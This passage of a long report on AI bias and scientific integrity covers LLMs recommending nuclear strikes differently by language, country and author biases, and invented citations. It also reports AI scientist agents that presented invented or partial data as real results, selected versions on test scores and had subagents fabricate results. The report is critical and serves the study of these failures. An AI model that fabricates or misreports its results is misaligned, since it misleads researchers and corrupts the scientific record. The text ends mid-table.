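The language a model works in can change its advice even when the states are imaginary. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nation called Alpha on the last move of a contest with Beta. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and a strike would guarantee victory without retaliation. The prompt does not mention civilians or morality. Each model answered 30 times in each of four languages, with Alpha losing, level or already winning. The table shows how often two of the models recommended a strike.

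| Model and Alpha's position | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, winning | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |

Two other Claude models also launched less often in Japanese. The remaining five models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a strike in most runs regardless of language. French made Claude Sonnet more restrained when Alpha was winning but made Gemini launch every time, so other languages are not generally safer than English.

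Touchent tested whether the language of the question or of the reasoning mattered more by telling Claude Sonnet which language to reason in while Alpha was winning. With an English prompt, Claude launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80 and 7 per cent. The language of reasoning therefore had the larger effect. However, adding the instruction to reason in English raised launches from 40 to 93 per cent, so an apparently harmless sentence had about as large an effect as the language of reasoning.

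The cause is uncertain. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells on their victims, and that models draw on this when they reason in Japanese. In English, Claude launched in one of the 13 runs where its reasoning used moral terms and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. That fits the explanation, although a model's written reasoning may not show what determined its answer. The task was also presented as a board game that Alpha's leaders expected to win, because some models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use.

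This effect is more likely to be an embedded bias than most of the differences between real states, because Alpha and Beta have no history or doctrine that could justify different advice in Tokyo and Washington. But the experiment can't show which language gives the biased answer, and there is no good reason to assume that English is neutral.

### Is the North Korean gap a bias?

In the nuclear benchmark described earlier, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues called differences of this kind country-specific biases in their 2025 study, but they decline to do so in the nuclear study, because states have different nuclear doctrines and calling a difference a bias would require a neutral reference point.

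Some evidence supports their caution. France ranked close to Russia, and China just below Britain, so the ranking does not simply divide the West from the rest. In a small sample of answers that the researchers read, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Other states, such as Pakistan, threaten early nuclear use to deter a stronger conventional army, and a model that ignored such differences would give poor analysis.

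However, doctrine can justify only part of what the models did. It is good evidence of what North Korea would do, but the models had to recommend what it should do. North Korea often makes nuclear threats, but this may be bad policy, so the habit alone is not a reason to recommend another threat. The models may also have misunderstood the doctrine, or be repeating how English-language news describes North Korea.

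Choi and colleagues distinguish two standards. By one, a model is biased if its picture of a country differs from reality, and by the other, if its picture differs from an ideal in which everyone gets equal treatment. They prefer the first for countries, since states really do behave differently. That works for votes, which leave a record. It does not work for nuclear crises, which are fortunately too rare to give a rate for each state. A neutral reference point for the North Korean gap would therefore have to settle four matters:

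1. Whether the model is forecasting a state's behaviour or advising it.
2. Which facts may affect the answer, such as the state's arsenal, doctrine and conventional strength. The prompt should state them.
3. What those facts support. Experts from several countries could answer the same scenarios without seeing the states' names.
4. How far answers differ by chance, which requires repeated runs and a swap between states that should make no difference.

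Suppose a tester replaced each country's name with "State X" and listed the relevant facts about it. If the nuclear rate were 26 per cent with North Korea's facts and 12 per cent with America's, the facts would account for 14 of the 21 points and the names for the other seven. Experts would have to judge whether the 14 points were reasonable. The seven would be hard to defend unless the names had conveyed something important that the list left out. The test would understate the effect of the names if the model recognised North Korea from its description.

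*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) shows how to meet the fourth requirement. The researchers asked 24 models for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else, and varied the nationalities of the user and the other party. Swapping two neutral countries produced no bias beyond chance, nor did swapping nationalities in requests that shifted no power. These checks allowed them to show that the models were slightly more willing to help weaken someone on the American side than on the Chinese side. The odds of refusal were 17 per cent lower when the target was on the American side, although refusal rates differed by less than two percentage points.

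Nobody has yet run such a test on the North Korean gap, so it could mostly reflect the country's doctrine or mostly a stereotype. The distinction matters even to states that would never let a model advise them on nuclear weapons. Military staff who used a model to play North Korea in an exercise, and treated its answers as a forecast, might overestimate the risk of a nuclear attack and decide to strike first.

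### Judging papers by their authors

Pantha, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Challenges in Guardrailing Large Language Models for Science* that scientific models may favour particular institutions, positive results or the dominant theory in a field. These biases, which do not concern race or sex, can be mistaken for good judgement because well-known institutions do publish a lot of good work.

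There is no agreed score for a paper's quality either, but a neutral reference point is much easier to find than for a nuclear crisis. A tester can give a model the same paper with a famous author, an unknown author and no author, and use the anonymous version as the reference. An author's reputation may be some evidence that the data are sound, but a reviewer who can read the methods and results needs it less.

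Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, ran a test of this kind on 330 economics papers, varying the authors' sex, prominence and institution. Three of the four models, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, gave significantly higher ratings to papers attributed to top male economists or elite institutions than to the same papers without names. With 8,910 ratings, even a small difference can be significant, so the result is stronger evidence that the bias exists than of how many decisions it would change.

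Human reviewers can be strongly biased too. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, sent reviewers a finance paper co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. When only the laureate's name appeared, 23 per cent recommended rejection. The share rose to 48 per cent with no name and 65 per cent with only the junior author's name. The two experiments used different papers and scales, so they can't show whether models or people are more biased, but both suggest removing the names as a remedy.

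Removing researchers' names does not stop a model from favouring a style of writing. In *AI–AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had models choose between papers based on abstracts written by people or by LLMs. The models tended to prefer the LLM-written abstracts, and more strongly than a small group of human raters did. If that preference carries over to full reviews, researchers who write their own prose could lose out to those who have a model polish it.

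Models also favour highly cited papers when they suggest references. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) removed the citations from machine-learning papers and asked models to fill the gaps from memory. The suggestions resembled the papers' original references but favoured highly cited work more strongly, even after the researchers allowed for when and where that work was published. A highly cited paper is often the right one to cite, and it also appears more often in the models' training text. The bias could reinforce itself if later models learn from papers whose references were suggested by earlier ones. Suppose authors choose the better known of two equally relevant papers 60 per cent of the time, and a model suggests it 80 per cent of the time. If half of all authors follow the model, the better-known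 paper will get 70 per cent of the citations rather than 60.

### Why one shared bias can be worse than many

A model no more biased than the average reviewer can still do more harm if many journals use it. Suppose 1,000 sound papers come from little-known universities, and each journal wrongly rejects 20 per cent of them. If the journals' mistakes are independent, an author who fails at one can try another, and only eight papers will fail at three in a row (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If all three journals rely on one model that always rejects the same 200 papers, all 200 will fail, even though each journal's error rate is still 20 per cent.

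The same reasoning applies to averages. If n judges each make errors with variance v, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is r, the variance of their average error is

v × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If judges' errors are independent, their correlation r is 0, and the variance of the average score shrinks towards zero as judges are added. If a typical error is one point on a ten-point scale, the typical error of the average of 25 judges is 0.2 points. If r is 0.5, it is about 0.7 points, and adding more judges will barely reduce it. For repeated runs of one model, r is the share of the error that is systematic, so asking the model 25 times is a poor substitute for asking 25 people with different prejudices.

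People's prejudices are not independent either. The reviewers in the Nobel experiment tended to share the same bias, so the true number of papers that fail at three human-run journals is probably well above eight. A single model also has an advantage over a thousand reviewers, because its developer can correct a known bias everywhere at once. The argument therefore applies most strongly to biases that nobody has looked for, or that can't be recognised because there is no agreed reference point.

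Using several models may not reduce bias much. The four models in the Security Council study came from American, French and Chinese developers, and all four, including the Chinese one, judged China less cooperative than its votes implied. Martorell and colleagues found no sign that the bias they measured depended on the developer's country. A foreign ministry that checked an American model's assessment against a Chinese model's might take their agreement as independent confirmation, even though both models probably learned from much of the same text.

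## Scientific integrity when an agent does the research

An agent that does research can introduce false results into the scientific literature, a risk beyond that of a reviewing model keeping sound ones out. It makes hundreds of small choices about data and methods, and the finished paper mentions few of them. The rules for making and reporting those choices assume that the people who sign a paper know how the work was done.

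### Integrity and misconduct

The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity, which the federation of European academies, ALLEA, revised in 2023, rests on four principles:

- reliability, or quality in the design, methods and analysis of research;
- honesty, or doing and reporting research in a transparent, fair, full and unbiased way;
- respect for colleagues, participants, society and the environment;
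- accountability for research from the idea to its publication.

Misconduct is a much narrower idea. The US rule for research funded by the Public Health Service, last revised in 2024, covers three acts. Fabrication is making up data or results. Falsification is manipulating the research process, or changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research. Plagiarism is taking other people's ideas or words without credit. The act must depart significantly from accepted practice, and the person must have committed it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The rule excludes honest error.

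Suppose a paper on a drug trial includes 40 patients who never existed. If the scientist invented them, she committed fabrication. If a software fault copied 40 rows of data despite her taking reasonable care, she made an honest error. Either way, the paper is unreliable and needs correcting. An agent makes these cases harder to classify because it can invent patients without the scientist who publishes the paper knowing.

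### A task that no model had seen

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines whether two open-source AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, follow the norms of machine-learning research. Researchers in this field usually divide their data into a training set for fitting a model, a validation set for choosing between versions of it, and a test set reserved for one final measurement.

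A system might succeed at a familiar task only because the answers were in its underlying model's training data, so Luo and colleagues invented a new task. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule accepts or rejects. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The system has to design a program that learns the rule from examples, test it and write a paper about the results. Because the researchers controlled the rules and the data, they could design a separate experiment for each of four pitfalls.

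One pitfall is that an agent may choose easy datasets. The researchers offered 20 datasets of increasing difficulty under meaningless names and told each system to pick four. They also listed the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list, whatever the order, in 82 per cent of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 made 47 per cent of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see the previous scores, and 18 per cent when it could not. The instructions may have encouraged the choice of easy datasets, because they required a justification based partly on how the datasets matched the algorithm's strengths.

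To detect leakage of test data into training, Luo and colleagues randomly reversed 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels without telling the systems. A method that had not seen the test labels should then score at most about 80 or 70 per cent, while one that had could score higher. They found no such leakage in 40 runs, but The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97 to 100 per cent in four runs. The researchers traced its impossibly high scores to runs in which it had used only part of the data or generated its own. Part of the original data would still have contained reversed labels, so the near-perfect scores probably came from generated data.

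Agent Laboratory also used a partial dataset in one run and an invented one in another, and neither paper disclosed this. According to its log, it invented the data to speed up training or prototyping. Testing code on invented data is common and acceptable, but a paper that presents the result as a score on the real dataset is misleading, and this is the closest that either system came to fabrication.

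Misuse of metrics means reporting whichever measure of success looks best. The systems had two equally valid measures, one giving more weight to items with many shapes and the other to items with many colours. Luo and colleagues placed errors in the test data so that one measure would come out lower. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on the order of the instructions. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where it was less flattering. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs and only the shape measure, which was more flattering, in the other three. The AI Scientist v2 reported both in 22 of 40 runs, but in 16 it reported neither and used other measures. The researchers found no evidence of deliberate misuse in either system, though such arbitrary choices still make results hard to compare.

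The clearest failure was post-hoc selection, which means running many analyses and reporting those that came out best. Both systems try several versions of an experiment and use an LLM to choose the most promising. It sees the test scores, which should play no part in the choice. The researchers took five versions from each of 20 projects, with training, validation and test scores that all ranked the versions in the same order. They then reversed the order of the test scores only. If the LLM ignored test scores, its choices would stay the same. The table shows how they changed over 200 trials in each condition.

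| System and version chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst in training and validation | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2, best in training and validation | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst in training and validation | 0% | 49% |

This is a flaw in the scaffold as much as in the model. Seeing the test scores would tempt a human researcher to use them, so good practice keeps them hidden until the end. The developers could likewise withhold the scores from the LLM that makes the selection.

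### How selection inflates a score

Selecting on test results inflates a score because the winner is usually lucky as well as good. Suppose an agent tries n versions of a program, and each is really right 70 per cent of the time. On a test set of m items, chance typically moves a version's score by

s = √(0.7 × 0.3 / m)

If the versions' errors are independent, the highest score will exceed 70 per cent by about c × s on average. The factor c depends only on the number of versions and is about 1.2 for five, 1.9 for 20 and 2.5 for 100. The table gives the average inflation in percentage points.

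| Versions tried | 100 test items | 1,000 test items | 10,000 test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 9 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 11 | 3.6 | 1.1 |

If an agent tries 20 versions of a program on 100 patients and reports only the best score, it would report about 79 per cent even if each version is right 70 per cent of the time. Testing the best-scoring version once on new patients would give a score of about 70 per cent. The inflation is smaller when the versions make many of the same mistakes, as versions of one program often do.

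Luo and colleagues' selection experiment is strong evidence that the systems select on test scores, but it does not show that their published scores were badly inflated. The test set had 10,000 items, and choosing among five equally good versions on a set of that size would add only about half a point to the score. The danger is greater in fields such as medicine, where a test set may contain only a few dozen patients.

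### What an auditor can see

A paper that reports one score looks the same whether the agent tried one version or fifty. Luo and colleagues tested whether an LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect pitfalls like this, using 200 projects for each one, half of which contained it. With only the paper, the LLM was right 51 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74 per cent of the time, and the share of post-hoc selection cases it caught rose from 32 to 67 per cent.

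Human experts might have done better with the paper alone, but the study did not test them. The researchers planted some of the flaws by hand and edited the logs to match, because neither system had leaked test data or clearly misused metrics. Flaws that arise naturally could be harder to spot.

Even with the logs, the auditor wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the projects that did not contain the flaw. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submitted papers have a flaw. At the measured rates, the auditor would flag 78 of them and 270 of the 900 without it, so only about one flag in five would be correct. A journal could use the flags to decide which papers an expert should examine, but it would be unfair to reject papers because of them. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the logs and code of machine-run research. This seems right, since a human expert would need them too.

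### Harsher accounts of the same study

The researchers have described their results more strongly in public than in the paper. According to Library Learning Space (2026), Shah said in a May talk at the World Conferences on Research Integrity that both systems had done unacceptable things, including making up data and running an experiment many times but reporting only the best outcome. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* adds that the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. In an earlier talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) said that the systems do peek at test data, while the paper states that neither did.

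Much of this conflict comes from wording. A system that generates a dataset and reports the result as if it came from the real one has made up data in the ordinary sense. Kasirzadeh may have used "peek" to mean the selecting LLM's access to test scores. The paper treats this access as post-hoc selection because the programs themselves did not learn from the test data.

NDTV's suggestion that the agents invented results to cover up failures is harder to reconcile with the paper, which does not show that a disappointing experiment came first. The paper's explanation is that small or invented datasets were easier to compute with, and that the systems' internal feedback seemed to favour quick ways of getting high scores. This behaviour fits the functional definition of deception given earlier better than any definition that requires an intention to mislead.

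The developers largely accept the criticism. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told Science that the findings deserve to be taken seriously, according to NDTV. He added that such systems already come with many disclaimers about the need for human oversight at every stage. Jeff Clune, who worked on The AI Scientist, said his team does not advocate publishing the systems' output as it is. These are reasonable replies, but a disclaimer only helps if users act on it. People automate a whole study largely to avoid doing each stage themselves, and those under pressure to publish have the least time to check the work.

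### Asking an agent for the result one wants

Few scientists hand a whole study to an AI scientist system. More of them give a dataset and a question to a coding agent, which writes and runs programs. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) cites a finding that 20 per cent of quantitative social scientists, and 39 per cent of economists, regularly use coding agents. These agents make it easy to try many analyses. If a policy has no effect and an agent tests it in 20 independent ways, there is a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^20) that at least one test is significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

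*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) tested whether two coding agents would take advantage of this when asked. The researchers told them to choose, from several defensible analyses, the result closest to the hypothesis, which predicted a negative effect. Over 20 runs, 26.0 per cent of one agent's estimates were significantly negative, compared with 18.7 per cent without the instruction. For the other agent, the figures were 24.7 and 23.4 per cent. The margins of error overlapped fully, so there is no clear evidence that either agent produced more negative results when told to, but the study was too small to rule out a modest increase.

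The instruction had a more visible effect on how the agents interpreted their results. In one run, an agent stretched the threshold for significance to use a p-value of 0.10. In five of 20 runs with the instruction, compared with one of 20 without it, the second agent adopted a rule that counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two estimates was significantly negative. Such a rule can nearly double the chance of a false positive, even when every number in the paper is correct. A reviewer who reran the code would get the same numbers and might miss the problem.

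Analysts can also reach different results without any pressure. When the second agent was not given the instruction, about 23 per cent of its estimates were significantly negative and 16 per cent significantly positive, all from the same data. People differ about as much. In a 2022 study by Nate Breznau and colleagues, 73 research teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. About a quarter of their estimates were significantly negative, about a sixth significantly positive and the rest neither. Since running an agent 20 times costs little, a researcher could publish the whole range of results instead of one. This would show how much the results depend on the choice of analysis, although runs of the same model may all overlook the same thing.

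An agent also has an advantage over a human analyst, because researchers can rerun it from the start with no memory of the first dataset. *Inference after coding agents* uses this to correct a p-value for selective analysis. In a simplified, invented example, an agent reports an analysis with a p-value of 0.03. The researchers shuffle the data to remove any real effect and rerun the agent on 1,000 shuffled versions. It chooses the same analysis 150 times, and in 30 of those the result is at least as strong as the original. When the agent chooses this analysis, a result this strong therefore arises by chance 20 per cent of the time, so the corrected p-value is 0.20. The method requires the full agent and its original instructions, which a journal would have to ask for.

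### Errors that look like results

The selective choices in these studies all favour an attractive result, but an agent can also damage the scientific record through errors that favour nobody. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to repeat a published analysis of 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for a disease of the retina. In nine runs, the agent had only the aims of the study and wrote its own plan. In nine more, it followed a detailed plan from the researchers, and one of these runs failed completely. (Another nine runs only proposed research questions.)

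Simple results, such as the median time until an eye reached good vision, were almost identical across the 17 completed runs. However, in seven of the nine runs in which the agent wrote its own plan, it left the same 184 eyes out of a group that should have had 5,978. A single comparison in the code had excluded cases exactly on a cut-off. Repeating the analysis would not have revealed this, because most of the repeats contained the same mistake. A good plan did not guarantee good code either, as two of the best plans led to some of the worst code.

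When given the researchers' own plan, the agent got the size of this group right in nearly every run, but it made a different error. The researchers had written in the plan that the number of injections should be left out of a statistical model, and had explained why, but the agent included it in all eight completed runs. In the published analysis, each extra five letters that a patient could read at the start raised the rate of reaching good vision by 43 per cent. In four of the eight runs, this figure was only 22 to 26 per cent. The code ran without warnings, and the lower figures looked plausible.

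Most of the written summaries matched the agent's own numbers, but those numbers were sometimes wrong. In one run, a coding error reversed a result, and the summary reported that better eyesight at the start was "paradoxically" linked to keeping good vision for a shorter time. An eye doctor would probably question that, but a reader from another field might take it as an interesting finding. In another run, the first program crashed and the summary described a corrected version without mentioning the change, so anyone who ran the original program could not reproduce the result.

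The researchers also found flaws in the published analysis, which violated one of its own statistical assumptions and ignored that some eyes belonged to the same patient. The agent copied these flaws without checking for them. When the researchers told it to run the standard checks, it did so in 17 of 18 runs. The study tested one agent on one dataset that had already been cleaned, so its error rates may not apply elsewhere. Most of the errors were failures of reliability rather than honesty, and a clinician without statistical training could easily have published them in good faith.

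### Honest papers that were not good enough

Newer agents did better on honesty in at least one small test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two machine-learning papers. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the findings. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power. The original authors graded the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

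The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help, but they were poor at deciding what the experiments showed. One tried several ways of detecting when a model's data had changed. When these failed, it argued that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "proof by example". The agents' own automated reviews never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar weaknesses.

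Yet Kirgis and colleagues found no significant sign in the logs and code that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper more convincing. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, although seven of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had predicted that they would cherry-pick. In five cases, a subagent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught all five before the final draft.

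David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, nevertheless thought its results were "clearly a result of post hoc choices". Both judgements may be right. An agent can report every experiment accurately but choose the experiments after seeing earlier results, and without a clear reason. Such a paper is honest but not reliable, so it falls short of the European code even though no one has committed misconduct.

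It is too early to conclude that newer models have solved the problems Luo and colleagues found. The scaffolds were different, and the instruction to double-check may explain much of the improvement. Two papers are also a very small sample, and the reviewers had preferred answers to the questions and knew that an agent had written the papers. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and they acknowledge that this could have affected how they designed and interpreted the study.

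Kirgis and colleagues also describe how developers can select whole papers after the fact. Producing a paper with an agent costs little, so a developer can submit many and announce only those accepted. If each of ten weak papers has a 15 per cent chance of getting through review, the chance that at least one is accepted is about 80 per cent. An acceptance is therefore weak evidence of a system's quality unless the developer says how many papers it submitted, as the developers of The AI Scientist v2 did.

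### Who answers for an agent's misconduct?

If an agent invents data and a researcher unknowingly publishes them, it is natural to hold the researcher responsible. The argument for this runs:

1. Misconduct requires acting intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
2. An agent has no intentions and knows nothing, so it cannot commit misconduct.
3. Someone must answer for a false result.
4. So the researcher who published it must answer for it.

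The second premise is open to the functionalist objection discussed earlier, but that objection barely affects the argument here, because a university can't usefully bar an agent from applying for grants whether or not the agent has intentions. The last step is weaker because "answer for" can mean correcting the record or accepting blame, and the reasons for expecting each from the researcher are different.

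The duty to correct the record does not depend on fault. A researcher who learns that her paper contains invented data must tell the journal, even if she could not have known earlier. Scientists already accept this duty for honest errors, and it would make no sense to relax it when an agent made the error.

Blame does depend on fault, and the US rule sets a fairly clear standard: a researcher is reckless if she is indifferent to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Someone who publishes an AI scientist system's paper without opening the logs is probably reckless, because the developers' disclaimers and published studies have made the risk known. But a researcher can read the logs, rerun the code and still miss the problem without being reckless. Even with complete records, Luo and colleagues' automated auditor missed a third of the cases of post-hoc selection.

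A doctor who can't read code could not have found the extra variable in the eye study, but she could have known that she was unable to check the analysis and asked a statistician to do it. If she is at fault, it is for relying on unchecked work rather than for missing the error. The same reasoning applies when there is too much work to check. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes agents that run several subagents in parallel. If they take 500 steps overnight and each step takes two minutes to check, the researcher has nearly 17 hours of reading to do the next day. If she chose to produce that much work, she can't excuse a missed error by saying there was too much to read.

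In some cases, though, the researcher's earlier choices were all reasonable. Suppose a company sells an agent that keeps detailed logs, and an independent laboratory has tested it. A fault makes the agent replace missing measurements with invented ones and record them in the log as real. A careful researcher checks the log, finds nothing wrong and publishes. She has to correct the paper, but it would be unjust to find her guilty of misconduct. The company was better able to prevent the error, but rules on research misconduct are written for people who do research and may not cover a company that only sold the software. A paper could therefore contain made-up data without anyone being guilty of misconduct.

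A better way to close this gap than blaming researchers regardless of fault is to keep requiring them to correct errors even when they were not at fault, punish only carelessness, and make developers liable through their contracts for faults that users could not have found. Blaming researchers regardless of fault, as the law sometimes makes employers pay for harm their employees cause, would give them a strong reason to check. But it would also punish careful and careless researchers alike, and discourage anyone who found an agent's error from reporting it.

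The gap also matters for detecting further errors. Investigators can re-examine the other papers of a research assistant who invents data, but when an agent invents data, there may be no culprit to investigate, and the same model may have made the same error in hundreds of other laboratories. If a university counted only findings of misconduct, its total could fall while the amount of invented data rose. Hospitals already report faulty medical devices so that other users can check theirs. Laboratories could report faults in research agents in the same way, naming the model, the scaffold and the affected papers, whether or not anyone was to blame.

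## Citations, summaries and peer reviews written by LLMs

Researchers use LLMs to write papers, summarise earlier studies and review submissions, so LLMs can put errors into the scientific record even when people have done all the research. Suppose a doctor is writing an article on treating fever in cancer patients. She asks an LLM for a source, and it invents a plausible paper. It also summarises a trial in which antibiotic tablets worked as well as a drip in low-risk patients, but leaves out the words "low-risk". A busy reviewer misses both mistakes, and the journal publishes the article. A year later, a triage agent retrieves the article and advises a high-risk caller to take tablets at home. Researchers have measured how often LLMs invent sources and leave out such details, but hardly anyone has traced one of these errors through to a patient's care.

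### Why models invent references

A model without a search tool produces a reference as it produces any other text, by predicting likely words. The reference can therefore list real researchers and a real journal under a title that belongs to no paper. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, reviewed six early studies in which ChatGPT had invented 51 per cent of 732 references.

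Newer models fabricate fewer references but are still unreliable. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without searching the web. They counted a reference as fabricated if none of four databases contained a paper with that title. The fabrication rate ranged from 10 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98 per cent for Ministral 3B, a very small model. Across the five models released in 2026, it was 35 per cent. Opus had the lowest rate partly because it declined to answer 52 per cent of the time, and 21 per cent of the references it did give were fabricated.

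These rates may overstate the problem in ordinary use. Fifty of the passages came from papers whose original reference was invented, so some of them may have had no real paper to find. Agents that can search should also do better. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), attempts to solve the problem all rely on the model looking references up instead of recalling them.

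The lookup has to supply the whole reference, because models often attach the wrong authors to a real paper. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each named a real paper, with a working identifier, about 77 per cent of the time. Opus listed the right authors for 79 per cent of those papers, but Sonnet did so for only 29 per cent. When Sonnet got them wrong, it had usually kept the first author and made up the rest.

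### Invented references in published papers

Nobody can check millions of references by hand, so researchers use software to flag titles it cannot find. Most flags are false alarms, caused by misread PDFs or by obscure works missing from the databases. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented. At the field's SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of confirmed invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

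Two larger studies also had people check every flagged reference. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from conferences on AI and computer security, and the work took 16 people about a month. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined papers from three leading conferences on language technology. The largest published count of individual cases comes from an audit of biomedical papers by Topaz and other colleagues, published as a letter in The Lancet in May 2026. They used AI to separate invented references from formatting differences, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The table shows the share of papers with at least one bad reference.

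| Papers checked | What the checks confirmed | Earlier share | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56,381 from AI and security conferences | 739 of 2,530 flagged references | 0.89% (2020–2024 average) | 1.61% (2025) |
| 17,842 from language-technology conferences | 295 of 2,950 flagged papers | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
| 2.47 million biomedical papers | 4,046 references, by a method rated 91% accurate | 0.04% (2023) | 0.36% (first weeks of 2026) |

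If the 91 per cent means that 91 per cent of the flagged references were invented, about 360 of the 4,046 were genuine. The audit probably missed far more invented references than that. According to Practical Neurology, the audit left out references without PubMed identifiers and did not estimate how many invented ones it failed to find.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for 111 million references from four collections of papers and measured the share they could not match to any known work. They did not judge whether individual references were invented. Before LLMs, the unmatched share was stable and reflected ordinary errors, so they attributed the later increase to LLMs. They estimate that there were about 147,000 invented references in 2025 alone. The increase was larger in papers whose wording suggested heavy LLM use, which supports their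 explanation.

Zhao and colleagues put the excess in biomedical journals at 0.27 per cent of references in August 2025. With about 51 references per paper, that would be nearly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, compared with the 51 per 10,000 that the Lancet audit found late that year. The audit excluded references without identifiers, which probably explains much of the gap. Zhao and colleagues would also overestimate the total if authors have begun to cite more real works that databases do not cover. The true figure probably lies between the two, but both methods show a steep rise from about the middle of 2024.

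### How they get past authors, reviewers and editors

Topaz began his audit after an AI tool added an invented reference to one of his own papers. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, he told a Chinese interviewer, 林 (2026), that he had checked the references. According to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, the invented reference passed several layers of review before an editor noticed it.

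Reviewers are unlikely to catch more invented references than an author who is looking for them. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 77 per cent of reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly. Invented references can also be easy to miss, because there are often few in each paper. Sakai and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the affected papers had only one or two suspicious references, in lists with a median length of 39.

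Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79 per cent of invented references in submissions to the preprint server arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. They also compared 2,241 biology preprints with their published journal versions and found that 85 per cent of the invented references remained. That figure may be somewhat too high if some references counted as invented were real works missing from the databases, since authors had no reason to remove those.

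People were adding false references to the literature long before LLMs. *Fictional biomedical bibliographies in the Era of ChatGPT* describes how someone mistook the title of an 1887 paper, "O úplavici" (Czech for "On dysentery"), for its author's name. Other writers copied the mistake without reading the paper, and a standard index of medical zoology added "Dr" to the name O. Uplavici. The error lasted until 1938. Some of the 2020 to 2024 conference papers in the table also predate ChatGPT, so LLMs cannot be responsible for every bad reference.

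LLMs have nonetheless changed the kind of error. Uplavici's paper existed, and a reader who looked it up could find the real author. When an LLM invents a paper, a reader who doubts the sentence citing it has no evidence to examine. The sentence may still be true, because authors often write a true statement first and then ask an LLM for a source.

### Summaries that claim too much

A reference can be real and still not support what a paper says about it. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Even when asked to be accurate, most of the models gave broader conclusions than the original texts did. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. Leaving "low-risk" out of a summary of the fever trial would be an error of this kind,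 and software that only checks whether references exist would not detect it.

Newer models tended to do worse than older ones in that study, but all ten date from early 2025 or before. SciConBench, the test described earlier that compares agents' answers with Cochrane reviews, provides more recent evidence. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) scored the agents on the 268 questions whose reviews appeared too late for the original models to have learned from them. The table gives the combined score for precision and recall, where 1 is perfect.

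| System | No web access | Open web | Web with Cochrane answers blocked |
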